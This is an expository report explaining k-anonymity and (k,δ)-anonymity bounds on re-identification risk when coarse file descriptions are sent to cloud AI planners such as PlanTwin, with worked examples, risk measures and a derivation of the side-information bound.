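# Re-identification risk under k-anonymity and (k,δ)-anonymity bounds when data is released to untrusted AI services

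## What is released to an untrusted AI service, and what counts as re-identification?

Re-identification means working out which person, file or other object a record describes after the names have been removed. Census offices and hospitals have long faced this risk when publishing data about people they promised not to name. It now also arises when people use AI models run by other companies. A user who doesn't trust the operator with the raw data can send coarse descriptions instead, such as "an old configuration file" in place of the file itself. *k-anonymity* requires each description to fit at least k objects equally well, so that a recipient who knows nothing further has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right one. *(k,δ)-anonymity* adds an allowance, δ, for whatever else the recipient knows.

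### Why the data leaves the user's machine

The strongest models run on other people's servers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone may download, have lagged behind them by an average of four months since January 2026. But the best open-weight models are far too big for a laptop, and the ones that fit are much weaker. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six small local models on planning tasks. The best scored about 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 for choosing the right operations, while a cloud model with full access to the data scored 0.84.

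An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a file reader or a command line. The software adds each tool's output to the text that the model reads next, so an agent discloses data as it works, whereas a person who types a question into a chatbot chooses what to disclose. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a help page for the programming agent Claude Code, the program runs on the user's machine but sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* describes a set-up in which datasets stay on the customer's own server, "apart from what Claude reads into the conversation", and this report is concerned with the data that falls under that exception.

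*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives examples of data that leaks this way. A routine command that lists running programs can print an experiment's full command line, including an access key, which then stays in the transcript for every later turn. A file path such as /Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf reveals a user, a company and a layoff even if no one opens the file.

Filters that strip out names and keys miss some sensitive items. The pattern-matching filter that Yu and colleagues tested let through 16.5 per cent of the sensitive items they had planted, and 88 per cent of those in programming tasks. A thorough filter may leave the model too little information to do its task. When Xia and Park replaced private values with bare labels, each of four cloud models completed 2.5 per cent of a set of test tasks, compared with 93.5 per cent or more with the raw text.

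### PlanTwin and some relatives

PlanTwin sends an AI service a description of the data instead of the data itself. Guangsheng Yu, Qin Wang and three co-authors built it at the University of Technology Sydney and Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO. *IEEE Transactions on Services Computing* published *PLANTWIN* (2026) after a preprint in March. Trusted software on the user's machine reads the real files and turns each into a short record with fixed fields and a set of permitted values. This step is called *schema projection*. A language model in the cloud, the planner, receives only these records and the links between them. It returns a plan, such as a security audit of one item and a comparison with another. A local gatekeeper checks each step, runs it on the real files and sends back a cleaned result. If a developer wants to review an authentication module and compare it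 with a payment module, the planner receives records of two code files with those roles, an unnamed container of secrets and a few dependency links. File names, developers' identities, keys and edit history stay on the machine.

Other designs from 2026 set different limits on what is released. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with personal assistants that search for medical appointments. The cloud model gets a neighbourhood instead of an address and a week instead of a date, and the device settles the rest using details it has kept. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each private value with a labelled token. The cloud model can then plan to subtract RENT from BALANCE without seeing either figure, and the device restores the numbers before running the calculation.

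Such tokens can hide a value completely without guaranteeing a minimum group size, because the surrounding text may still fit only one person. Yuan and colleagues also do not aim to protect the information that a token's label reveals. The k-anonymity bounds apply to generalised records, where many objects can share one description.

### The recipient

These systems assume that the operator is what security researchers call *honest-but-curious*. The operator runs the model faithfully and returns proper answers, but may try to learn whatever it can from what it receives. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider can keep and inspect every request. Seeam and colleagues note that the assumption does not depend on the retention policy, since a cloud model needs access to its input to answer.

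An AI service can count as untrusted even if its operator has no bad intentions. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, caution against relying on a recipient's lack of motive to identify people. Motives change, and identification can happen by accident or because outside circumstances force it. The draft accepts contractual promises only as a complement to technical measures. The Board also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, which matters when the recipient is an AI company.

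In PlanTwin, the planner sees every record, the operations it has requested and their cleaned results over the whole conversation. The operator may add outside knowledge, such as public code repositories, standard project templates or a good guess at the software the firm uses. If the operator knows that the project uses Django, a common web framework, it can infer more from the label "authentication module". Yu and colleagues also consider a planner that chooses its requests to draw out details about one file, and they claim only partial protection against it.

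The data holder must keep secret the raw data (files, names, paths, passwords and exact values) and the key that links each record's random label to a real file. But the method is not secret. PlanTwin's prompt describes the record format to the planner, so a careful analysis should assume that the recipient knows which categories exist and roughly where their boundaries lie.

Yu and colleagues exclude three kinds of attack: those that take over the local machine, those that use side channels such as timing or message size, and those that rely on strong prior knowledge of the target population beyond what their own matching tests cover. The last exclusion is a major limitation, because attackers re-identify anonymous-looking records by matching them with outside knowledge.

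### Ten files

Suppose a small firm has ten files in a project folder, and an agent describes them to a cloud model. The first two columns below stay on the firm's machine. The recipient gets the other three, where "recent" means edited within the last 30 days.

| File name (local) | Days since last edit (local) | Kind | Age | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| login.py | 3 | code | recent | nothing sensitive |
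| billing.py | 9 | code | recent | nothing sensitive |
| search.py | 12 | code | recent | nothing sensitive |
| export.py | 21 | code | recent | nothing sensitive |
| salaries.docx | 5 | document | recent | personal data |
| redundancies.docx | 8 | document | recent | personal data |
| sick_leave.docx | 17 | document | recent | personal data |
| lease.docx | 200 | document | old | nothing sensitive |
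| floor_plan.docx | 410 | document | old | nothing sensitive |
| vpn.conf | 95 | configuration | old | password |

The file name is a *direct identifier* because it points to one file by itself, as a social security number points to one person. Kind, age and contents are *quasi-identifiers*. They don't name a file, but combining them narrows down which file it could be. Five of the files are documents and three are old, but only two are old documents. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both.

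Replacing a number of days with "recent" or "old" is *generalisation*. Without it, a recipient who could look up the edit dates could tell all ten files apart, because no two files have the same number in the second column.

Suppose the adversary is interested in redundancies.docx. That file is the *target object*, the real object that the adversary tries to match to a record. Its released record is "document, recent, personal data", the same as those of salaries.docx and sick_leave.docx. These three files form the target's *equivalence class*, or anonymity set, which contains all the objects whose released record is identical to the target's on every disclosed field. The folder's classes contain four, three, two and one files. k is the guaranteed minimum class size, so a guarantee covering every file in the folder could offer no more than k = 1, because no other file has the same record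 as vpn.conf.

The *candidate pool* is the set of all objects that the adversary considers before looking at the record. An adversary who has seen a listing of the folder starts with ten files, while one who knows only that the record came from a customer of the AI company may start with millions. The pool is easy to confuse with the class, partly because Yu and colleagues use k for the class in their theorem and for the pool in their matching experiment. If the record fits only vpn.conf in a pool of ten, the adversary will identify that file every time, not one time in ten.

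*Side information* is whatever the adversary knows about the target apart from the released record. The folder listing is side information, and without something like it the adversary has no names to attach to records. Side information can also make one member of a class more likely than the others. If the press has reported that the firm is about to cut jobs, and the planner is asked to summarise a recent document containing personal data, redundancies.docx is a better guess than the sick-leave list, even though all three files still have identical records.

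### Matching, learning and linking

Re-identification in the strict sense is a correct match between a record and its object. An operator with the folder listing can match "configuration, old, password" to vpn.conf with certainty. Without side information, the operator might establish that the record is unique in the folder and still not know which file it describes. The EDPB also distinguishes these situations. Its "record isolation" test checks whether a combination of values belongs to a single individual. If one does, further analysis must determine whether anyone could use it to single that person out.

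An adversary can learn a sensitive attribute without matching a record to a file. Suppose the operator knows that redundancies.docx is a document edited last week and wants to find out whether it contains personal data. All three recent documents in the folder do, so the operator learns that redundancies.docx does too, without knowing which of the three records belongs to it.

An operator can also link records across sessions, building up a profile of a file without learning its name. PlanTwin gives objects new random labels in each session, but if "configuration, old, password" appears on Monday and again on Thursday, the operator may reasonably suppose that both records describe the same file and combine what the two sessions revealed. The EDPB's linkage test concerns separate datasets. According to *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, data passes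 if nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same individual in a different dataset.

The 1/k bound covers only matching. Yu and colleagues define a separate measure for linking across sessions. They offer some mitigation, but no formal bound, for what a planner may infer from a project's structure, such as the type of software or the shape of the organisation.

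When the objects are people, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) judges anonymity from each recipient's position. The same record can therefore be personal data for the firm that made it and anonymous for an independent recipient that cannot match it. But if the AI company only processes data on the firm's behalf, the EDPB applies the firm's perspective to both. A record that the firm can trace to a customer is then personal data for the AI company too, however unlikely the AI company is to match it.

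### A published table and a stream of requests

In the older setting, someone publishes a table once. A hospital releasing patient records, for example, has every row, so it can choose the categories, count how many patients share each combination of values, merge or drop the rare combinations, and publish when the smallest group is large enough. Recipients may have side information the hospital didn't anticipate, but the hospital still knows its group sizes.

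An AI service receives records one request at a time. The agent describes the files that the current task touches, and the planner's reply helps to determine what the agent describes next. Files appear, change and disappear between requests. The firm with ten files could quickly count its classes and see that vpn.conf stands out. With thousands of files and more fields for each, the firm may never do the count. Even a local count might not be enough to determine the re-identification risk, because the operator's candidate pool can include other customers' files, which the firm cannot inspect.

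PlanTwin's anonymity theorem assumes that the target's class has at least k members, but the software does not check this. Instead, its gatekeeper enforces a *disclosure budget*. Each field revealed about an object adds a set number, the *field cost*, to a total, and the gatekeeper refuses further details that would take the total past a cap. Yu and colleagues mention continuous k-anonymity monitoring as a stronger variant, which they did not build, and they describe the records as "not intrinsically anonymous". To quote 1/k for a particular file, a user would have to find k some other way.

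## How does k-anonymity turn a group size into a probability of identification?

k-anonymity is a rule for counting rows in a table, and its definition contains no probability. The figure 1/k comes from combining the count with assumptions about what the recipient knows and how they guess. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced the rule in 1998, after it was clear that removing names from medical records did little to hide the patients.

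### Putting names back on medical records

The Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held records on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. It believed the records were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Each record still contained a birth date, a sex and a five-digit ZIP code. As Sweeney (2002) recounts in *k-Anonymity*, the Cambridge voter list cost twenty dollars and gave the same three details next to each voter's name and address. William Weld, then the governor of Massachusetts, lived in Cambridge. Six voters on the list had his birth date, and three of them were men. Weld was the only one of those three in his ZIP code, so anyone with both files could pick out his medical record.

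*Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) reports how many people on a list of 54,805 voters could be singled out by a few personal details. Birth date alone was unique for 12 per cent of them, birth date and sex for 29 per cent, birth date and five-digit ZIP code for 69 per cent, and birth date and full postal code for 97 per cent.

### The definition

Samarati and Sweeney start with a requirement about people. Every combination of quasi-identifier values in a release must be one that "can be indistinctly matched to at least k individuals". A data holder can't check this directly, because that would take a copy of every outside list a recipient might use. They therefore add a definition that the data holder can check with the table alone:

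*A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values that appears in it appears in at least k rows.*

Sweeney illustrates the definition with a table of eleven patients. The quasi-identifiers are race, birth year, sex and ZIP code, and an asterisk replaces the last digit of the code. The eleven rows fall into five equivalence classes:

| Race | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Number of rows |
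|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | male | 0214* | 2 |
| Black | 1965 | female | 0213* | 2 |
| Black | 1964 | female | 0213* | 2 |
| White | 1964 | male | 0213* | 3 |
| White | 1967 | male | 0213* | 2 |

The smallest class has two rows, so the table is 2-anonymous. The original also lists each patient's medical problem. That column doesn't affect the count, because Sweeney assumes recipients cannot look up medical problems elsewhere.

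A data holder can raise k by generalising further or by deleting the rows that fit no large group, which is called *suppression*. In the folder of ten files, vpn.conf limits k to 1. If the firm released only the age of its old files, not their kind or contents, the three old files would have identical records and k would rise to 3.

### From k rows to 1/k

Suppose an adversary sees a released record r and wants to know which object it describes. Let C be the record's equivalence class within the adversary's candidate pool, and let n be the number of objects in C. The bound follows in four steps.

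1. **Rule out the objects that don't fit.** Generalisation follows fixed rules, so each object can produce only one record. An object whose record would differ from r cannot be the source. The source must be in C.

2. **Compare the objects that do fit.** Every member of C would have produced r with certainty, so seeing r gives the adversary no reason to prefer one member to another. Their relative odds stay as they were before. Write P(x) for the probability that the adversary gave to object x before looking at the record. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives

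 P(x given r) = P(x) ÷ (the sum of P(y) over every y in C).

3. **Assume that the members of C were equally likely to begin with.** The n terms in the sum are then identical, and the probability for each member is 1/n.

4. **Apply k-anonymity.** If every class has at least k members, n is at least k, and 1/n is at most 1/k.

The file redundancies.docx shares its record with two other files, so its probability of identification is one in three. An adversary who believes the three files equally likely can do no better than pick one at random.

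Step 3 assumes that all n candidates are equally likely, which counting them cannot establish. Side information such as the press report of job cuts makes some candidates more likely than others, and the best guess then succeeds with probability greater than 1/n.

Step 4 makes the less obvious assumption that the number of rows the data holder counts in a table equals n, the number of objects the adversary still considers possible. The two can differ. In Sweeney's table, two black men born in 1965 have the same quasi-identifier values. If one recognises his own row by the medical problem, he knows the other row belongs to the other man. In general, someone who can find their own row in a class of k has only k − 1 candidate rows for anyone else in it.

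### A property of a table and a claim about an adversary

The value of k depends only on the table and the chosen quasi-identifiers, but the probability of identification also depends on who is trying to identify someone. The health-data researchers El Emam and Dankar write that any record in a k-anonymised dataset has a maximum probability of 1/k of being re-identified. This is a common formulation, but it leaves its assumptions unstated.

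Samarati and Sweeney show that a k-anonymous table satisfies their requirement about people if it contains at most one row per person and the list of quasi-identifiers includes every released attribute that a recipient could find elsewhere in combination. Under these conditions, k matching rows belong to k different people, so any complete outside list will contain at least k people who match.

A table with one row per hospital visit can break the first condition, because five visits by the same patient might produce five identical rows. Those rows would count as 5-anonymous even though they all describe one person. Rapports minoritaires' *Analyse critique de De identification Guidelines for structured data* (2026) argues that because the 2025 guidelines from Ontario's privacy commissioner rest on k-anonymity, they are hard to apply to a database in which the same people appear in several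 places. An AI agent's transcript has the same problem, since two identical records may both describe vpn.conf.

The second condition fails when the recipient knows something that the data holder assumed was private. Soria Comas (2013), in *Improving data utility in differential privacy and k-anonymity*, gives the example of Alice, who is looking for her friend Bob in a table of incomes and diseases. His postcode, sex and age narrow her search to a class of k rows. If she also knows his disease and nobody else in the class has it, she can identify his row and learn his income, even though the table is still k-anonymous. Samarati and Sweeney accepted that a data holder cannot always know what each recipient knows, and they looked to policies, laws and contracts for protection in such cases.

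### Writing the probability into the definition

Soria Comas, whose doctoral supervisor was the privacy researcher Josep Domingo-Ferrer, proposed a definition that starts from the adversary. Suppose a data holder turns an original table into a published one by some method, and the adversary knows the published table, the method and an outside list of named people. The published table satisfies *probabilistic k-anonymity* if, whatever the outside list, the adversary's chance of correctly linking any person on it to that person's published record is at most 1/k. In symbols, for every person e and every matching rule the adversary might use,

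P(guess(e) = true match(e)) ≤ 1/k.

The definition doesn't require any two records to look alike. Ordinary k-anonymity is one way to satisfy it, and Soria Comas offers others that rely on shuffling. Suppose Ann is 34 and earns 30,000, and Beth is 36 and earns 50,000. The data holder tosses a coin to decide whether to swap their ages before publishing. An adversary who knows that Ann is 34 will find a row with that age, but the salary in it is hers only half the time. If the ages of k people are shuffled at random, Ann's age is equally likely to be paired with any of the k salaries, so the chance that it is paired with her own is 1/k.

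The data holder's shuffle makes the odds even, so this method doesn't need the assumption in step 3 above that the adversary finds the members of a class equally likely. But Ann's exact age remains in the file, so the adversary may be able to tell that she is in it. An adversary who already knows her salary can also undo the shuffle and learn any other private details in her row. To protect against that adversary, Soria Comas shuffles each private column separately, among rows with similar values.

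Shuffling also did less damage to the data. Soria Comas compared how well three methods preserved the correlations between columns in 1,080 census records. Ordinary k-anonymity with k = 11 did about as well as shuffling the quasi-identifiers with k = 25, or shuffling each private column separately with k = 300. The figure of 300 overstates the protection, because the method exchanges similar values and an adversary may still learn roughly what someone earns. Soria Comas acknowledges this and suggests a larger k to reduce the problem.

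Shuffling values between records can preserve the correlations a statistician needs, but an AI planner needs each record to describe one real object. If the shuffle moved "password" from the record of vpn.conf to that of lease.docx, the planner might schedule a password change for a lease. PlanTwin generalises its records instead, which keeps them true, but the 1/k figure still depends on the equal-likelihood assumption.

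### When the adversary knows that the target is in the release

El Emam and Dankar (2008), in *Protecting Privacy Using k-Anonymity*, distinguish two adversaries, the prosecutor and the journalist. The *prosecutor* is looking for a particular person, such as a defendant, and knows that this person has a record in the release. If f released records match the person's details, the chance of picking the right one is 1/f. The data holder doesn't know whom the prosecutor will look for, so the safe assumption is someone in the smallest group of matching records. In a k-anonymous release that group has at least k records, so the *prosecutor risk* is at most 1/k.

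The *journalist* wants to embarrass the data holder by identifying someone, no matter who. This adversary starts with a released record and searches a list of a wider population. If F people on the list match the record, the chance of naming the right one is 1/F. Other papers, such as *Utility-driven assessment of anonymized data via clustering*, define the journalist as an attacker who does not or cannot know whether the target is in the data. Under either definition, the group that matters is the one in the population. Everyone in the release also belongs to the population, so F can't be smaller than f, and it is often much larger.

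In an example from El Emam and Dankar, a data holder has records on 14 people and wants k = 2, which would limit the risk to 50 per cent. It groups ages into ten-year bands and deletes three records that are still unique. The adversary has a list of 31 people, and even the rarest combination in the release matches four people on it. The *journalist risk* is therefore 25 per cent, half of what the data holder would accept.

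If the data holder had owned the list of 31, it could have counted matches there, and five-year bands would have kept the risk at 50 per cent with no deletions. The requirement that each record match at least k people in the population is called *k-map*. Sweeney described k-anonymity as a special case of k-map for data holders who can count only their own table.

To see how large the difference is in practice, El Emam and Dankar drew thousands of samples from three real populations: 23,590 Ontario doctors, 95,412 American veterans and 101,034 records of fatal crashes. They made each sample 5-anonymous and then measured the journalist risk against the full population. The risk was far below the expected 20 per cent for small samples and approached 20 per cent as the sample grew to include nearly everyone. In some small samples, this unneeded protection meant deleting as many as half of the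 records.

They recommend k-anonymity wherever a prosecutor is plausible, and an approximation to k-map where only a journalist is. An adversary can be sure that the target is in the release if the release covers all or nearly all of the population. Other people may also know who took part. For example, colleagues know who was interviewed for a survey if staff miss half a day of work for it, and people tell their friends that they have joined a clinical trial.

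An AI operator can be in either position. Its customers may together have thousands of old configuration files that contain a password, so an operator who couldn't tell the customers apart would be very unlikely to identify vpn.conf. But operators usually know which account sent a record, and if the operator also has a listing of the firm's folder, F falls to one.

The task itself can make the operator a prosecutor, meaning an attacker who knows that the target is in the release. Suppose the agent describes a single file, and the user's instructions make it obvious that the task concerns the redundancy list. Three files in the folder fit the description, so F is 3. But the operator knows that the redundancy list is in the release, which has only one record, so f is 1 and the match is certain.

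### The average over all records

A third adversary, such as a company compiling a mailing list, wants to match as many records as possible and accepts some wrong matches. Only the overall success rate matters in this case, and Dankar and El Emam (2010) developed a measure for it, *marketer risk*, in *A method for evaluating marketer re-identification risk*. *The Costs of Anonymization*, a case study with clinical data, shows how marketer risk relates to prosecutor risk. Each record's risk is 1 divided by the size of its class. The dataset's prosecutor risk is the highest of these values, and its marketer risk is their average.

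When the release covers the whole candidate pool, the average depends only on the number of classes. Suppose that N objects fall into m classes, with sizes n₁, n₂ and so on up to nₘ. Draw a target at random. The chance that it comes from the first class is n₁/N, and the adversary then picks it out with probability 1/n₁. The product is 1/N, because the size of the class cancels. Every other class also contributes 1/N, and there are m of them, so

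average success = m/N = number of classes ÷ number of objects.

The class sizes cancel because an adversary who matches the names in a class to its records at random gets one match right on average, whether the class has two members or two hundred. The expected number of correct matches in the whole dataset is therefore the number of classes.

With 100 objects in 20 classes, average success is 20 per cent. It stays at 20 per cent however the objects are spread over the classes, but the risk to particular objects varies enormously:

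| How 100 objects fall into 20 classes | k | Highest risk to any object | Objects identified with certainty | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 classes of 5 | 5 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 1 class of 1, 15 of 5 and 4 of 6 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| 19 classes of 1 and 1 class of 81 | 1 | 100% | 19 | 20% |

In the second row, one object is alone in its class, so an adversary who looks for it will always find it, which the average does not show. In the third row, 19 objects are fully exposed, while each of the other 81 has a risk of about 1.2 per cent.

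If every class has at least k members, there are at most N/k classes, so the average success rate is at most 1/k. But a low average doesn't guarantee that every class is large. An average of 20 per cent means that the classes have five members on average, so the smallest has at most five and may have only one.

The folder of ten files has four classes, so average success is 40 per cent. The risk ranges from 25 per cent for a file in the largest class to 100 per cent for vpn.conf. Sweeney's table has eleven rows in five classes, so its average success is about 45 per cent. This is close to the table's maximum risk of 50 per cent because its classes are nearly equal in size.

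The identity assumes that the adversary's target is drawn at random from the pool. An adversary who can choose targets will go for the objects in the smallest classes, so the average understates the risk. Some studies instead measure the proportion of unique records. This identifies fully exposed objects, but as El Emam and Dankar point out, it gives zero for any k-anonymous dataset with k of 2 or more. It therefore cannot distinguish a risk of 50 per cent from a risk of 1 per cent.

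### Thresholds in official use

To choose k, a data holder has to decide how much risk is acceptable. El Emam and Dankar reported that in 2008 some advisers suggested a minimum of 3, a common recommendation was 5, and data holders rarely went above 15. Those values correspond to maximum risks of 33, 20 and about 7 per cent.

Canadian and European authorities mostly describe the acceptable risk in words. The Government of Canada's *Privacy Implementation Notice 2023-01* (2023) tells federal institutions to set the level according to context, on the grounds that it is rarely possible to eliminate the risk completely. Canada's federal privacy commissioner also oversees private companies. In a report on a grocery company, summarised by the law firm Dentons, the commissioner required that there be "no serious possibility" of re-identification from the data, alone or combined with other available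 information.

Group size can be one of several safeguards that together meet this test. Mondaq's *Anonymization pitfalls* describes the commissioner's investigation of the Public Health Agency of Canada, which used data on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. The commissioner concluded that the risk was below the threshold. The agency relied on minimum group sizes, scrambled device identifiers, contracts that banned re-identification, and supervised access.

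The test in European Union law is whether anyone could identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology, but the law gives no figure. Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, note that no universal standard exists for quantifying privacy risk and that practitioners struggle to justify the measures they choose. In the United States, the privacy rule for health data offers a route called Safe Harbor, which *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025) cites as an example of a rule that prescribes a method. A hospital complies by removing a fixed list of identifiers, regardless of the size of the groups that remain.

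In its 2016 guidelines, Ontario's information and privacy commissioner (IPC Ontario) told data holders to determine an acceptable risk threshold for each release and measure the data against it. The guidelines contrasted this with the older practice of requiring five people per group in every release. The commissioner replaced them in October 2025 with new guidelines, which BLG's *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025) describes. According to DWW's *Ontario releases updated deidentification guidelines*, the process now has twelve steps and still includes choosing a threshold.

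The argument for varying k by recipient is that anyone can attack a public file, and the publisher can't take it back, whereas a known recipient may be bound by a contract and subject to audits. On this reasoning, releasing data to an AI company that has promised not to re-identify anyone might justify a smaller k than publishing it on the web. The European Data Protection Board takes a stricter view of such promises, which leaves less room for a smaller k.

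Fixed numbers are more common in medicine. *Proposal and Assessment of a De-Identification Strategy to Enhance Anonymity*, a study of hospital data in a public cloud, used k = 3 because the applicable national guidelines set that minimum. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications* describes a drug company that adopted a maximum risk of 0.09 for results it publishes. The company considered this limit conservative and chose it for public data, where an attacker may already have background information. A class of 11 gives a risk of 0.091, which is just over the limit, so meeting it strictly requires a class of at least 12.

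The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada also describe a numerical approach in their guidance on publishing clinical reports. Manufacturers have been slow to adopt it, and *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* suggests that one reason is doubt about whether it protects patients well enough.

*The Costs of Anonymization* explains that a data holder can apply a risk threshold to either the highest risk in the dataset or the average. A threshold therefore means little until the data holder specifies which risk it limits. Suppose that 1,000 records fall into 90 classes. The average risk is 90/1,000, or 0.09, which meets a threshold of 0.09 even if some of the records are unique. If the same threshold applied to the highest risk, every class would need at least 12 members.

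## What does (k,δ)-anonymity add, and what does δ measure?

The 1/k bound fails when side information, such as the news of job cuts, favours one member of a class. (k,δ)-anonymity allows for this. PlanTwin's goal is that, whatever strategy the adversary uses,

P(the adversary names the target) ≤ 1/k + δ,

where k is the size of the equivalence class that schema projection produces. Yu and colleagues prove a version of this in an appendix, as Theorem 1. The proof gives a formula for δ, so anyone with figures for the class size and the strength of the side information can calculate the bound.

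### Measuring side information

Let i stand for what the adversary has learned about the target from sources other than its record. For each file in the class, ask how probable it is that the adversary would have learned i if that file were the target. This probability is the file's *likelihood*, written L(x) for a file x. Theorem 1 assumes that, within a class, no likelihood is more than η times another:

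L(x) ÷ L(y) ≤ η for every x and y in the class, and for everything the adversary might learn.

If η is 1, the information is equally probable whichever file is the target, so it is no help in choosing between them.

Suppose the operator of the cloud model sees that the user wants a summary in time for Friday's board meeting. The operator estimates that half of all requests about a redundancy list would come with such a deadline, compared with a quarter of those about salaries and a tenth of those about sick leave. The largest ratio is 0.5 to 0.1, so η must be at least 5. If the deadline ruled out the sick-leave list altogether, the denominator would be zero and no finite η would be large enough.

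The theorem also assumes that the members of the class were equally likely targets before the adversary learned i. Any earlier knowledge that favours one of them must therefore count as part of i, and η must be large enough to cover it. PlanTwin's planner also sees which records depend on which, but the theorem's record contains only an object's own fields, so any link that suggests which file a record describes is side information too.

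### The proof

Let r be the released record and C its equivalence class, with m members. The theorem assumes that m is at least k.

1. Apply Bayes' rule inside the class, as in the derivation of 1/k. The equal starting probabilities cancel, which leaves

   P(x given r and i) = L(x) ÷ (the sum of L(y) over every y in C).

   For the redundancy list, this is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1), or 59 per cent.

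2. Make the rivals as weak as η allows. Call the most probable member b. Each of the other m − 1 members has a likelihood of at least L(b)/η, so the sum in step 1 is at least L(b) + (m − 1)L(b)/η. Dividing L(b) by that sum gives

   P(b given r and i) ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + (m − 1)/η) = η ÷ (η + m − 1).

3. Replace m with k. The right-hand side gets smaller as the class grows. Since m is at least k, the probability is at most η/(η + k − 1).

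4. Allow for every strategy. An adversary who names b is right with exactly the probability in step 2. Naming another member can't do better, and neither can choosing at random among several. The limit holds for each record and each piece of side information, so it also holds on average over all of them.

The result is

P(the adversary names the target) ≤ η ÷ (η + k − 1).

In the example, k is 3 and η is 5, so the bound is 5/7, or 71 per cent. The operator's actual chance is 59 per cent because the salary file has a higher likelihood than the worst case assumes. If its likelihood were also 0.1, the operator's chance would equal the bound.

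No smaller bound would hold in general. For example, suppose an informant names one file from a class of ten, choosing the right one with probability 5/14 and each of the nine wrong ones with probability 1/14. The ratio of these probabilities is η = 5. An adversary who always accepts the informant's choice will be right 5 times in 14, which is the formula's value for k = 10 and η = 5.

Step 4 also means that the bound doesn't depend on the recipient's computing power. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues use this to support an extension they haven't built. The cloud service would turn the records into a temporary project of dummy files, where the planner could run tests before settling on a plan. They argue that k and δ would stay the same because the dummy files would contain only information already in the records.

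The argument requires that the program that makes the dummy files use only the records, and that the planner have no outside knowledge of the real files, for example from memorising the codebase during training. The second condition also matters for PlanTwin in its current form. A model that has memorised some of a firm's code has side information about it, and η has to account for that.

### From the bound to δ

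δ is the difference between this bound and 1/k. Putting the two fractions over a common denominator gives

δ = η/(η + k − 1) − 1/k = (kη − η − k + 1) ÷ (k(η + k − 1)).

The numerator factorises, so

δ = (η − 1)(k − 1) ÷ (k(η + k − 1)).

When η is 1, δ is zero and the bound is 1/k again. The table shows how the bound for a class of ten rises with η.

| η | δ for k = 10 | Bound for k = 10 | Class size needed for a bound of 10% |
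|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 8 points | 18% | 19 |
| 5 | 26 points | 36% | 46 |
| 20 | 59 points | 69% | 181 |

These figures can also be expressed as the number of equally likely candidates that would give the same risk, which from step 2 is 1 + (k − 1)/η. With η at 5, a class of ten protects its members no better than a class of 2.8 would without side information. With η at 20, the equivalent class size is 1.45.

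In large classes, the side information multiplies the risk by almost η. A class of 1,000 has a nominal risk of 0.1 per cent, and an η of 5 raises the bound to just under 0.5 per cent. In small classes the multiplier is lower, because the probability can't go above 1.

For the same reason, a small δ does not by itself mean low risk. With η at 5, δ is about 0.08 for a class of 46, 0.26 for a class of ten and 0.38 for a class of three. But it is zero for a class of one, because 1/k is already 100 per cent and side information cannot raise it. The file vpn.conf is alone in its class, so it has the lowest δ of the ten files and the highest risk. Comparing two releases therefore requires the sum 1/k + δ.

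### Choosing a class size

Let p be the highest risk that the data holder will accept. Setting η/(η + k − 1) to be no more than p and solving for k gives

k ≥ 1 + η(1 − p)/p.

With a cap of 10 per cent and an η of 5, the class needs 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 members, whereas a data holder who ignored side information would require only ten. Under the drug company's limit of 0.09, the minimum rises from 12 to 52.

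If k is fixed, the same inequality shows how much side information the class can withstand:

η ≤ p(k − 1)/(1 − p).

The three recent documents containing personal data carry a risk of at most 50 per cent if η is no more than 2. The board-meeting deadline exceeds that. This version may be more useful in practice, since a firm may be able to judge whether "twice as likely" is plausible even if it can't put a figure on η.

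### Not a failure probability

The symbol δ has a different meaning in *differential privacy*, a widely used guarantee for methods that add randomness to what they publish. A method is (ε,δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ only in one person's record, the probability of any set of outputs from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other, plus δ. The data holder sets ε and δ separately, and δ allows rare outputs that exceed the e^ε limit.

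Values of δ are usually tiny. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) gives an example with ε = 1.8 and δ = 0.00001. In that example, an adversary's belief about a person can change by at most 46 percentage points, but this limit holds only with a specified high probability.

In PlanTwin, "(10, 0.01)-anonymity" would mean that the risk is at most 11 per cent. Someone used to reading δ as a failure probability might take it to mean a 10 per cent risk with a 1 per cent chance that the protection fails. Theorem 1 has no failure event, so if its assumptions hold, the bound always holds. Once k and η are fixed, the data holder cannot choose δ freely. With k at 10, a δ of 0.01 requires η to be no more than about 1.11, which means that nothing the operator knows may make any file more than 11 per cent likelier than another, and a press report or a deadline could easily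 do so.

In differential privacy, the counterpart of η is e^ε. *Techniques d'anonymisation tabulaire* (2020) shows that if a sensitive value has n possibilities, an adversary who sees a differentially private output can deduce the right one with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + n − 1). This is PlanTwin's formula with e^ε in place of η and n in place of k. With two possible values and e^ε equal to 3, the limit is 75 per cent.

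The mathematics is the same, but in differential privacy the data holder's own method enforces the ratio, and adding noise lowers it, whereas η describes what the recipient might find out elsewhere. The data holder can estimate η but cannot lower it, and if the estimate is too low, the calculated bound will be too low as well.

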